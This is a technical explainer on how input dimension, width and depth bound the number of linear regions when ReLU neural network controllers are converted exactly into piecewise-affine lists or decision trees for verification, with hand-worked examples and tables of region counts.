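# How state dimension, width and depth limit the exact conversion of ReLU controllers into piecewise-affine form

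## What exact conversion produces and what is being counted

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the state of a physical system, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum, and returns an action, such as a motor torque. Engineers increasingly train neural networks for this job. The simplest are feedforward networks, in which signals pass from the input through one or more hidden layers of neurons to the output, without cycles. A ReLU controller is a feedforward network in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias, and then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

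Every step in a ReLU controller's network is either affine (linear plus a constant) or a ReLU, which has two affine pieces. The controller is therefore a continuous piecewise-affine function. Its input space divides into finitely many polyhedra (flat-sided cells), and within each one the action is an affine function of the input. Exact conversion means writing this function out without approximation, either as a list of polyhedra with their affine laws or as a decision tree that returns the same action as the network for every input.

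Exact conversion is practical for small networks with a few state variables, but becomes impractical fairly abruptly beyond that. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that in principle converts any fully connected ReLU network. They ran it only on networks with at most four inputs, because beyond that the number of polyhedra exploded and the running times became intractable. The number of polyhedra depends on four quantities: the input dimension n₀, which for a state-feedback controller is the number of state variables; the width n, which is the number of neurons per hidden layer; the depth L, which is the number of hidden layers; and the total number N of hidden neurons.

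### Why a verifier wants the pieces

If the controlled system, called the plant, is linear, its next state is Ax + Bu for state x and action u. On a polyhedron where the controller's law is u = Fx + g, the next state is (A + BF)x + Bg. The closed loop is then one affine map per polyhedron, and control theorists have long had tools for such systems. Robinson and colleagues point to methods for proving stability and for constructing invariant sets (sets of states that the system never leaves once inside) by tracing which polyhedra the state can move between. They also note that the exact solution of linear model predictive control, a standard optimisation-based controller, is piecewise-affine, so a converted network has a form that control engineers already know. Vincent and Schwager used the explicit pieces in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) to compute regions of attraction, the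 sets of starting states from which a system settles to an equilibrium.

Exact conversion helps less when the plant is nonlinear, but it still helps. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) converts a ReLU network that serves as a Lyapunov function for a closed loop, which may contain a neural controller. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity V whose decrease along every trajectory proves stability. Within each polyhedron the gradient of V is constant, so the decrease condition ∇V · f(x) < 0 is nonlinear only through the dynamics f, and checking V at the corners is enough to show that it is positive. Verifiers that bound the network and the dynamics together over the whole domain get loose bounds and have to split the domain many times. In the paper's illustration, a candidate with eight hidden neurons and two state variables yields 16 polyhedra. Ten contain violations,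 which the training procedure then uses as counterexamples.

Decision trees offer a similar advantage. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) found that verification ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for MountainCar, a benchmark with two state variables, and twice as fast for CartPole, which has four. A logical formula for the network needs an extra variable and an either-or condition for each hidden neuron, while the tree's formula uses only the inputs and the action as variables.

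### From an activation pattern to a polyhedron

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern at a given input records whether each of the N hidden neurons is on or off, with one binary digit per neuron.

Now fix a pattern in advance, before choosing any input. Every ReLU then turns into something linear: multiplication by one if the neuron is on, by zero if it is off. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write this with a diagonal matrix D for each hidden layer, carrying a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. For a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and bias vectors b₁, b₂, b₃, the output becomes

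u = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Once the pattern fixes D₁ and D₂, everything here except x is constant, so multiplying out gives a single affine law u = Cx + d.

That law holds only for inputs that produce the assumed pattern. Under the pattern, the weighted sum entering each hidden neuron is also an affine function of x, so requiring the neuron to be on (sum positive) or off (sum zero or negative) gives one linear inequality. A network with N hidden neurons gives N inequalities, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a polyhedron. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states as a theorem that the exact behaviour of the network is the union of these polyhedra over all 2^N conceivable patterns, with the output affine on each.

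The inequality for a neuron in a deeper layer depends on the activation pattern of the layers before it. As Robinson and colleagues describe, a first-layer neuron switches along a straight line (a hyperplane when there are more than two inputs). A later neuron's switching boundary is straight only inside each polyhedron of the earlier layers and bends where it crosses from one to the next.

A converter therefore stores a list of records. Vincent and Schwager use four-part records (A, b, C, d), where the inequalities Ax ≤ b describe the polyhedron and Cx + d is the law that applies there.

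### A network small enough to do by hand

Take two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), u = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃.

When both inputs are positive, this controller pushes back in proportion to their sum until the action saturates at −1. Three switches allow 2³ = 8 conceivable patterns. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, in the order of the neurons:

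| Pattern | Inequalities | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | u = 0 |
| 100 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | u = −x₁ |
| 010 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | u = −x₂ |
| 110 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | u = −x₁ − x₂ |
| 101 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | u = x₂ − 1 |
| 011 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | u = x₁ − 1 |
| 111 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | u = −1 |
| 001 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | none |

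The law for 110, for instance, comes from deleting h₃ and replacing h₁ and h₂ with x₁ and x₂. Its polyhedron is a triangle, while the other six extend to infinity. No input realises 001, since two numbers that are zero or negative cannot add up to more than one. In the row for 000, the last inequality follows from the other two, so a converter can drop it. Robinson and colleagues point out that finding such redundancies generally means solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) for each inequality.

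The proportion of empty patterns can be much higher than one in eight in a larger network. Robinson and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 5 neurons to reproduce the motion of a damped pendulum. Its 20 hidden neurons allow 2²⁰ patterns, a little over a million, but the converted network had only 116 polyhedra. Many of those were small and contributed little to the shape of the output. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives an upper bound of 2^N on the number of activated regions, which is correct but almost useless as an estimate for a network like this one.

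### Patterns, regions and affine pieces

In the network above the counts agree: seven patterns that some input realises, seven polyhedra, seven different laws. A small change pulls them apart. Keep the output weights and replace the third neuron by h₃ = max(0, −x₁). The first and third neurons now switch along the same line, x₁ = 0, in opposite directions. Since −max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) is just −x₁, the controller simplifies to

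u = −x₁ − max(0, x₂).

Of the eight conceivable patterns, 101 and 111 are impossible because x₁ and −x₁ cannot both be positive. Of the remaining six, 000 and 010 occur only where x₁ = 0, on half-lines with no area. The other four correspond to the four quadrants of the plane. The function itself has only two affine pieces, one for x₂ ≤ 0 and one for x₂ > 0, because crossing the line x₁ = 0 flips two neurons whose effects on the output cancel.

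A converter can leave out the half-lines without losing anything, because the function is continuous and the law of either neighbouring quadrant gives the right action there. "Region" will therefore mean a full-dimensional polyhedron of inputs that share one activation pattern, which gives the changed network four regions. An affine piece is a maximal connected set on which the function follows a single affine law, even if the activation pattern varies within it.

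Stargalla and colleagues give an exact test for such cancellation in networks with one hidden layer. The test groups neurons that switch along the same hyperplane, so each neuron's weighted sum is a multiple cᵢ of one reference sum. If aᵢ is the output weight of neuron i, the kinks cancel exactly when the total of aᵢcᵢ over the neurons with positive cᵢ equals the total over those with negative cᵢ. In the changed network both totals are −1. If the totals differ, the regions on the two sides of the hyperplane have different laws. Weights drawn at random will almost never pass the test, apart from neurons that have no effect on the output, so regions and affine pieces usually coincide in a network with one hidden layer. With more layers, regions can share a law without such a coincidence, because a first-layer neuron can switch without affecting the output if every later neuron it feeds is off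 on both sides.

Stargalla and colleagues analyze a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Seven activation patterns occur, but two occur only on half-lines, so there are five regions. On three of these regions, the control law is −y. Their union is everything below the x-axis plus a wedge above it, a connected shape with an inward corner. This affine piece is not convex, so no single set of inequalities Ax ≤ b can describe it, and a list of polyhedra must split it in two. The shortest possible list for this function therefore has four entries, compared with five regions and three affine pieces.

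The case illustrates a wider muddle. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in common use and proved that the counts always fall in the same order, from activation patterns at the top to distinct affine laws at the bottom. For the three small networks the six counts are these:

| What one counts | Hand-worked network | Same network, third neuron changed | Two-layer network of Stargalla and colleagues |
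|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns that occur | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Full-dimensional regions | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewest convex pieces | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Open connected pieces | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Closed connected pieces | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Distinct affine laws | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The last three rows agree here, but they can differ in other cases. If two areas with the same affine law touch only at a corner or along a thin slice, they form one closed connected piece but two open ones. If they do not touch at all, they are two pieces on either count but still share one law. Stargalla and colleagues give a function of two variables with nine open pieces, eight closed pieces and seven laws.

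Papers that appear to bound or count the same thing often do not. According to the classification by Stargalla and colleagues, two much-cited 2014 papers differ in this way, with Montúfar and co-authors using the closed connected definition and Pascanu and co-authors using the open connected one. In the same classification, the 2018 bound by Serra and co-authors applies to full-dimensional regions, while the counting program in that paper counts all activation patterns. More recently, Yarbrough and colleagues define a region as a maximal open connected set on which the network is affine, but use the term interchangeably with "activation region", whose facets are places where a neuron switches. The two definitions agree only if every switch changes the affine function that the network computes.

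Stargalla and colleagues decline to recommend one definition over the others, but the full-dimensional region seems the right unit for exact conversion. The methods described so far identify polyhedra by neuron signs, so they produce regions, and any merging of neighbouring regions that share a control law has to come afterwards. A function with few affine pieces can therefore still take a lot of computation to convert if the network that computes it has many regions.

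### Leaves

Converting the network to a decision tree adds another count, the number of leaves. A leaf is an end node, reached by the inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to it. In the construction by Chang and colleagues, each internal node tests which side of a hyperplane the input lies on. A node splits along a neuron's switching boundary if that boundary cuts through the set of inputs that reach the node. The algorithm checks this with a linear program and skips the split if either side is empty. In the hand-worked network, inputs with x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 need no test for the third neuron, so the empty pattern 001 does not appear in the tree. The tree has seven leaves, one per region, each with its affine law.

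Many controllers choose from a small set of actions instead of returning a number. Their networks compute one score per action, and an argmax picks the action with the highest score. Once no neuron is left to test, Chang and colleagues therefore split a node further wherever two scores change order, and declare a leaf only when one action has the highest score throughout the node's region.

Suppose the three original neurons feed two scores, a constant ½ for "coast" and h₁ + h₂ − h₃ for "brake". In region 000 the brake score is 0, so the controller coasts. In 101, 011 and 111 it is at least 1, so the controller brakes. The other three regions contain both actions, so the tree must split them, along x₁ = ½ in region 100, x₂ = ½ in region 010 and x₁ + x₂ = ½ in region 110. The seven regions therefore become ten leaves, although the controller has only two actions. Chang and colleagues use a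 smaller example with two inputs, one hidden neuron and three outputs. The neuron creates two regions, the argmax splits one of them, and two of the three resulting leaves return the same action.

Because this construction tests neurons first, no leaf covers more than one activation pattern, and the tree has at least as many leaves as the network has regions. The size of the representation therefore still depends on the number of regions when a tree replaces a list, and Chang and colleagues derive their bound on tree size from a bound on regions.

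### What has to be listed

A single record is small. Before the converter removes redundant inequalities, a record holds N inequalities with n₀ + 1 coefficients each, plus n₀ + 1 coefficients for each component of the action. For a few hundred neurons and a handful of inputs, that is a few thousand numbers. The difficulty is the number of records, since the converter must find every one, typically by solving linear programs, and store it. A shortcut to counting the records is also unlikely, because Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is intractable in general, even for one hidden layer.

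Whether a given controller can be converted therefore depends on how the total varies with n₀, n and L. The ceiling of 2^N does not show the effect of the state dimension, because it does not include n₀. The state dimension affects the total by limiting which patterns inputs can realise. In the hand-worked network, pattern 001 was empty because three lines cannot divide a plane into eight parts, whereas three planes can divide three-dimensional space into eight.

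## One hidden layer: why the input dimension is the exponent

With a single hidden layer, no switching boundary bends, so a layer of n neurons over n₀ inputs places n hyperplanes in n₀-dimensional space, and the controller's regions are the cells between them. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, used this correspondence to count regions, since geometers already knew how many cells such a hyperplane arrangement can have. The maximum is

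R(n, n₀) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n hyperplanes, and is zero if k exceeds n. Three neurons over two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, the count for the hand-worked network. A third input adds C(3, 3) = 1 to the sum, and all eight activation patterns can then occur.

Ludwig Schläfli found this formula in the nineteenth century. Papers on neural networks usually credit Thomas Zaslavsky, whose 1975 theorem also covers arrangements with fewer than the maximum number of regions. Stanley (2006), in *An Introduction to Hyperplane Arrangements*, calls that theorem perhaps the first major one in the subject.

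### Adding one hyperplane at a time

The proof is easiest to see in the plane. With no lines, the plane is one region. If it already contains m lines, a new line that crosses each of them at a different point is cut into m + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The new line therefore adds m + 1 regions, so n lines produce 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + C(n, 2) regions.

The same argument works in any dimension. When a new hyperplane H arrives, the older hyperplanes cut it into pieces. Each piece splits exactly one existing region, because regions are convex and H can pass through a convex set only once. But H is itself a space with one dimension fewer, and the n − 1 older hyperplanes cut it just as they would cut any space of that dimension. (Planes in ordinary space, for example, meet a new plane in lines.) So

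R(n, n₀) = R(n − 1, n₀) + R(n − 1, n₀ − 1).

For example, three planes divide ordinary space into eight regions. A fourth plane meets them in three lines, which cut the fourth plane into seven pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the total rises to 15.

The binomial sum obeys the same recurrence. A choice of k hyperplanes from n either leaves out the newest one or includes it, so C(n, k) = C(n − 1, k) + C(n − 1, k − 1), and adding these identities for k from 0 to n₀ gives this recurrence. Both the sum and the number of regions equal 1 when there are no hyperplanes, and also when the space has dimension zero, because it is then a single point.

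The input dimension becomes an exponent because, by the recurrence, a new neuron adds as many regions as the existing neurons could create with one fewer input. With one input, each neuron adds one region, so the total grows linearly. With two inputs, the n-th neuron adds n regions, so the total grows quadratically. Each further input raises the power by one.

### When a layer reaches the maximum

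The count is lower if an older hyperplane is parallel to the new one and so never cuts it, or if several older hyperplanes meet the new one in the same place. An arrangement is in general position if neither happens. Formally, any k hyperplanes with k ≤ n₀ intersect in a set of dimension n₀ − k, and any larger group has no point in common. For lines in a plane, this means that no two are parallel and no three pass through one point. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) states that an arrangement has the maximum number of regions if and only if it is in general position.

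Every group of up to n₀ hyperplanes has a common intersection and no larger group does, so by the formula, the number of regions equals the number of groups that have a common intersection, counting the empty group once. In the plane, this is one plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings.

In the hand-worked network, changing the third neuron's bias from −1 to 0 moves its line to x₁ + x₂ = 0, so that all three lines pass through the origin. The triangle with pattern 110 disappears, leaving six regions. Such coincidences require exact equalities among the weights. Pascanu and colleagues note that an arbitrarily small perturbation puts any arrangement into general position, and weights drawn from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability one. A network with one hidden layer therefore usually has as many regions over the whole input space as the worst-case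 bound allows, unlike deeper networks.

Training cannot lower this count gradually either. By Zaslavsky's theorem, the number of regions depends only on which hyperplanes intersect and which intersections contain others. Stanley illustrates this with two arrangements of four lines that both have ten regions, although one includes a triangle and a quadrilateral and the other includes two triangles. Rotating or shifting a neuron's hyperplane during training changes the shapes and sizes of regions, but their number changes only at an exact coincidence, such as two hyperplanes becoming parallel.

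This formula is compatible with the proof by Stargalla and colleagues that exact counting is intractable even for one hidden layer, because their result covers every possible choice of weights, including those with many coincidences. If the weights are known to be in general position, n and n₀ alone determine the count, so the hard cases are the degenerate ones.

### Two regimes

When n₀ is small compared with n, the last term of the sum dominates and the count is close to n^n₀/n₀!. For 64 neurons and two inputs, this approximation gives 2,048, and the exact count is 2,081. For six inputs, it gives about 95 million, and the exact count is about 83 million. For 17 inputs, it is almost seven times too high because n₀ is no longer small compared with n.

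When n₀ is at least n, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ⁿ, so every activation pattern occurs. With at least as many inputs as neurons, n weight vectors in general position are linearly independent, so every list of weighted sums, and hence every list of signs, comes from some input. With more neurons than inputs, the weight vectors must be linearly dependent. Hu and Zhang (2018), in *Nearly-tight Bounds on Linear Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, attribute the slower, polynomial growth in n to this dependence. In the hand-worked network, such a dependence among three weight vectors in the plane rules out pattern 001.

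The change between the regimes is gradual. With 64 neurons and six inputs, about one pattern in 220 billion occurs. The fraction rises to about one in 8,800 with 17 inputs, and with 32 inputs more than half of all 2⁶⁴ patterns occur.

*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes the single-layer region count as growing exponentially with input dimension. This is a fair description for a wide layer with few inputs, but each added input multiplies the count by a smaller factor. Once n₀ = n, further inputs add no regions.

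These growth rates carry over to verification. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives an algorithm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, including state-feedback controllers for linear plants, that solves linear programs on each region. Its running time is polynomial in the number of neurons for a fixed input dimension, but exponential in the input dimension. According to the paper, this is consistent with an earlier hardness proof, which encodes a logic problem as a verification problem with one network input per logical variable. In that proof, harder problems need more inputs as well as more neurons.

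### Doubling the width or adding a state variable

The table gives the maximum number of regions for layers of 64 and 128 neurons. Both columns of factors use 64 neurons as the baseline, and the last column gives the widest layer that stays below an arbitrary budget of a million regions. The final row uses 17 inputs, the size of the observation vector in HalfCheetah, a common simulated running robot.

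| Inputs n₀ | Regions, n = 64 | Regions, n = 128 | Factor from doubling the width | Factor from adding one input | Widest layer under a million regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 8,257 | 4.0 | 21.0 | 1,413 |
| 3 | 43,745 | 349,633 | 8.0 | 15.5 | 181 |
| 4 | 679,121 | 11,017,633 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 70 |
| 5 | 8,303,633 | 275,584,033 | 33.2 | 10.0 | 42 |
| 6 | 83,278,001 | 5,699,195,233 | 68.4 | 8.5 | 31 |
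| 17 | about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 7.2 × 10²⁰ | about 346,000 | 2.7 | 19 |

Doubling the width multiplies the count by roughly 2^n₀, because the count is a polynomial of degree n₀ in the width. Adding an input (one more state variable) multiplies it by roughly n/(n₀ + 1). The two factors are about equal when n is near (n₀ + 1)2^n₀, which is 32 neurons for three inputs, 80 for four and 448 for six. In wider layers, adding an input increases the count more than doubling the width does. With 64 neurons, this is the case for two or three inputs, but from four onwards doubling the width increases the count more.

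Because the input dimension is the exponent, it also determines how many regions each additional neuron can add. A designer with two state variables can use more than a thousand neurons and stay within a million regions, while one with six can use only 31. This does not mean that adding a dimension always increases the number of regions more than widening the layer does.

The permitted width falls by almost a factor of eight between two inputs and three, but only from 31 to 26 neurons between six and seven, so six inputs is not a sharp limit. For a single hidden layer, "two to six dimensions" is a boundary only if the width is fixed. With 64 neurons, the maximum number of regions passes one million between four and five inputs. With 20 neurons, it stays below one million up to 13 inputs, where R(20, 13) is 988,116, and passes it at 14, where R(20, 14) is 1,026,876. With 19 neurons, it stays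 below one million for any number of inputs, because it cannot exceed 2¹⁹, which is 524,288.

### Rank, not the nominal number of inputs

The relevant dimension can be smaller than the number of inputs. Let W be the first weight matrix, with one row per neuron and one column per input. If some direction v satisfies Wv = 0, moving the input along v changes no weighted sum, so no neuron switches. Every region extends without end along v, so a converter can ignore that direction when counting regions. Only the space spanned by the rows of W matters, and its dimension is the rank of W. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove the resulting bound, in which the sum runs up to rank(W) instead of n₀.

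Consider a controller that moves a cart to a target. Its inputs are the cart's position p, the target position r and the velocity v, and neuron i computes the weighted sum

aᵢ(p − r) + cᵢv + bᵢ.

Shifting the cart position p and the target position r by the same distance does not change the controller's output. The columns of W for p and r are negatives of each other, so W has rank two. With 64 neurons, the controller has at most 2,081 regions, compared with 43,745 for a general layer of the same width with three inputs. Replacing p and r with the single variable p − r gives an equivalent network with two inputs.

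The dependence has to be exact. If training on p, r and v separately produces columns that are only nearly opposite, W has rank three and the full count applies again. The extra regions come from triples of planes that now meet at a point, often very far away because the planes are almost parallel to a common direction. A count over the whole space includes these regions even if the cart can never reach them.

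Inputs can also be redundant when W has full rank. If a third sensor always reports a fixed linear combination of the first two, the measured inputs lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. This plane crosses at most 2,081 of the layer's 43,745 regions. Substituting the relation into the first layer before conversion removes the regions that the plane doesn't cross.

### Bounded domains and structured weights

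A physical controller works within limits on quantities such as angle and speed, and only regions inside those limits matter. Pascanu and colleagues show that one can shrink and shift any arrangement until all its regions intersect the unit ball, so the limits do not lower the worst-case number of regions. The limits can still lower the number considerably for a particular controller, so *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) assumes a sufficiently large box when it uses the full binomial sum.

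For weights in general position and a convex domain, the regions can be counted as before, but including only the groups of hyperplanes that meet inside the domain. If both inputs of the hand-worked network are restricted to values between −1 and 0.8, all three lines cross this square, but only one of their three intersection points, the origin, lies inside it. The count is then 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and the regions with patterns 101 and 011 disappear.

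Omitting the biases has a larger effect. A designer might do this so that the controller returns zero action at the origin, but every hyperplane then passes through the origin. The regions can be counted by placing a parallel copy of one hyperplane to one side of it. Every region on that side meets the copy, which has dimension n₀ − 1, and the other n − 1 hyperplanes cut the copy into at most R(n − 1, n₀ − 1) pieces. The opposite side is a mirror image, so the maximum is 2R(n − 1, n₀ − 1). For 64 neurons and six inputs, this is 15,332,480 instead of 83,278,001, and the exponent falls from six to five. The difference, 67,945,521, equals C(63, 6), which Stanley's formula gives as the number of bounded regions in the general arrangement, and these regions collapse when the biases go to zero.

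Structured weights can reduce the count much further. For example, a scheduler might receive six queue lengths and have one neuron for each pair, computing max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ). The general formula allows up to 9,949 regions for these 15 neurons. Adding the same amount to every queue leaves the differences unchanged, so the rank is five and the bound drops to 4,944. Because the neurons have no biases, it drops again to 2,942. The true number is only 720, because each region corresponds to an ordering of the six queues and there are 6! orderings. The rest of the reduction comes from dependencies between the boundaries, such as x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₃ together forcing x₁ = x₃. Stanley calls this the braid arrangement and remarks that regions are rarely so easy to count.

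Nothing in ordinary gradient training favours such exact relations, but a designer can impose them by sharing weights between neurons or fixing some at zero. Pruning can have a similar effect, and if it sets all of a neuron's input weights to zero, that neuron has no hyperplane and no longer counts towards n.

In a deeper network, the second-layer boundaries bend, so the first two layers together do not form a single arrangement, and the formula applies only within each first-layer region.

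## How depth and width multiply the worst-case count

Inside each first-layer region, the n neurons of the second layer contribute at most n hyperplanes. Because the region is convex, these hyperplanes cut it into at most R(n, n₀) pieces, the same limit as for the whole space. The first layer creates at most R(n, n₀) regions, so two layers together create at most R(n, n₀)².

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, apply this argument layer by layer. A network with L hidden layers of n neurons each has at most R(n, n₀)^L regions. For a fixed input dimension n₀ and depth L, this bound grows as n^(L·n₀), compared with n^(n₀) for one hidden layer.

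For a network with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, R(32, 2) is 529, so the product bound is 529² = 279,841. The bound rises to about 1.7 × 10⁹ with four inputs and about 1.3 × 10¹² with six.

Doubling both layers to 64 neurons multiplies the bound by about 15 with two inputs, 270 with four and 5,300 with six. Adding a third layer of 32 neurons increases it much more, by a factor of 529 with two inputs and about 1.15 million with six.

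### Folding the input space

The product bound assumes that the second layer cuts every first-layer region into the largest possible number of pieces. This is hard to achieve because the same n neurons have to cut all of the regions. Montúfar and colleagues showed that a network can get close to the bound by folding its input space. The early layers map many separate parts of the input space onto the same set of outputs, so any boundary that a later layer draws in that set appears in all of those parts.

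The construction is easiest to follow with one input x and a first layer of three neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 2x − 2), h₃ = max(0, 2x − 4), s = h₁ − h₂ + h₃.

Between x = 0 and x = 1, only h₁ is on and s rises from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the second neuron switches on and changes the slope from 1 to −1, so s falls to 0 at x = 2. The third neuron then changes the slope back to 1, and s reaches 1 again at x = 3. The graph is a sawtooth with three segments, each covering the full interval from 0 to 1. The network needs no extra neuron to compute s, because the next layer can include the alternating sum in its weights.

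The second layer has the same three neurons but takes 3s as input instead of x. As x goes from 0 to 1, 3s goes from 0 to 3, and the second layer produces a complete sawtooth of three strokes. As x goes from 1 to 2, s falls from 1 back to 0, and the second layer produces the same sawtooth in reverse. Six neurons therefore give nine strokes between 0 and 3. A third such layer gives 27, and L layers give 3^L. With five layers, 15 neurons produce 243 strokes, whereas a single layer of 15 neurons has at most 16 regions.

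The last layer does not have to fold anything, so its neurons can switch wherever they create the most pieces. If the second layer is the last and its neurons switch at s = ¼, ½ and ¾, they cut each of the three strokes into four pieces, which gives the network 12 regions between x = 0 and x = 3.

With more inputs, Montúfar and colleagues divide each layer except the last into n₀ groups of neurons, and each group folds one coordinate. For four inputs and 32 neurons, every group has eight neurons and folds its coordinate eight times. This produces a grid of 8⁴ = 4,096 boxes, and the first layer maps each box onto the same four-dimensional unit cube. A second layer of 32 neurons can cut the cube into R(32, 4) = 41,449 pieces, which then appear in every box, so the network has at least 4,096 × 41,449 regions, about 170 million. For L layers of n neurons, the general lower bound on the maximum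 is

⌊n/n₀⌋^((L−1)n₀) · R(n, n₀),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It grows as (n/n₀)^((L−1)n₀) · n^n₀. An earlier construction by Pascanu and colleagues gained only a factor of about n/n₀ from each additional layer. Folding every coordinate raises this factor to the power n₀, and so the state dimension multiplies the depth in the lower bound as well as in the upper one.

For x < 0, all three first-layer neurons in the sawtooth are off, so s is constant and no later layer can cut that half-line. Serra and colleagues avoid this by reversing one neuron so that it is active to the left of its switching point. With suitable slopes, three neurons then make four strokes instead of three, and two such layers have 4 × 4 = 16 regions. This equals the product bound, since R(3, 1) = 4. They prove that (n + 1)^L is the exact maximum for one input whenever the layers have at least three neurons. For several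 inputs and layers of at least 3n₀ neurons, the same change replaces ⌊n/n₀⌋ with ⌊n/n₀⌋ + 1 in the lower bound.

The table compares these limits for controllers with 64 hidden neurons. The true maximum for two layers of 32 lies between the values in the third and fourth columns.

| Inputs n₀ | One layer of 64: exact maximum | Two layers of 32: lower bound on the maximum | Two layers of 32: upper bound | Four layers of 16: upper bound |
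|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 152,881 | 279,841 | 3.5 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | 43,745 | 7,305,859 | 30,129,121 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 679,121 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 4.0 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 8,303,633 | 4.1 × 10⁹ | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 6 | 83,278,001 | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 4.9 × 10¹⁶ |

Raghu and colleagues call their upper bound asymptotically tight because the construction of Montúfar and colleagues matches its growth rate in n. The constants can still differ greatly. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (Hinz and van de Geer, 2018) shows that, for very wide layers, the ratio of the product bound to the 2014 lower bound is at most e^(n₀(L−1)). With six inputs, this limit is about 400 for two layers and about 160,000 for three.

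Comparing networks with equal numbers of neurons also overstates the advantage of depth, because a deep network has more weights per neuron. With four inputs and one output, two layers of 32 neurons have 1,249 weights and biases, as many as a single layer of 208 neurons. The single layer has up to 77 million regions, while the two-layer network can have at least 272 million. Depth therefore increases the maximum by a factor of 3.5 or more at equal numbers of weights and biases, compared with 400 or more at equal numbers of neurons.

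### Dimensions lost on the way through

The product bound also assumes that each region still has all n₀ dimensions when it reaches the next layer. In the earlier hand-worked network with two inputs and three neurons, this assumption fails in three of the seven regions. Where only h₁ is on, the layer's output depends on x₁ alone, so the layer maps the region to part of a line. The same happens where only h₂ is on. Where all three neurons are off, the output is a single point, so the second layer cannot divide the region.

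A second layer of three neurons can divide a line into at most four pieces and a plane into at most seven. After this first layer, four regions keep both dimensions, two keep one and one keeps none, so the total is at most 4 × 7 + 2 × 4 + 1 = 37, compared with 49 from the product bound. Hinz and van de Geer generalized this count. Their method keeps a histogram of how many regions have each dimension and updates it at every layer, assuming the worst case. Earlier upper bounds, including the one by Serra and colleagues, are special cases of this method.

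Serra and colleagues start from the number j_l of neurons that are off in layer l. At most n_l − j_l neurons are on, where n_l is the width of the layer, so at most n_l − j_l dimensions get through. A later layer cannot restore a lost dimension. Their upper bound on the number of regions is

Σ C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L),

where the sum runs over all lists of whole numbers (j₁, …, j_L) such that, for every layer l,

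0 ≤ j_l ≤ min(n₀, n₁ − j₁, …, n_{l−1} − j_{l−1}, n_l).

Each binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which neurons are off. The upper limit on j_l is the largest dimension that can reach layer l, just as the sum in the single-layer formula stops at n₀. To cover the worst case, the proof assumes that regions have as many neurons on as the count permits.

For two inputs and two layers of three neurons, j₁ can be 0, 1 or 2. If it is 0, there is one choice of off neurons, and the second layer makes at most seven pieces. If it is 1, there are three choices, with at most seven pieces each. If it is 2, there are also three choices, but the first layer's output has only one dimension, so each choice gives at most four pieces. The bound is therefore 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. This is more than the 37 found above because the bound covers every possible first layer, including those with no region where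 all the neurons are off.

The correction is large in very narrow networks. Serra and colleagues draw a network with two inputs and three layers of two neurons. It has 20 regions, while the product bound is 64 and their bound is 30.

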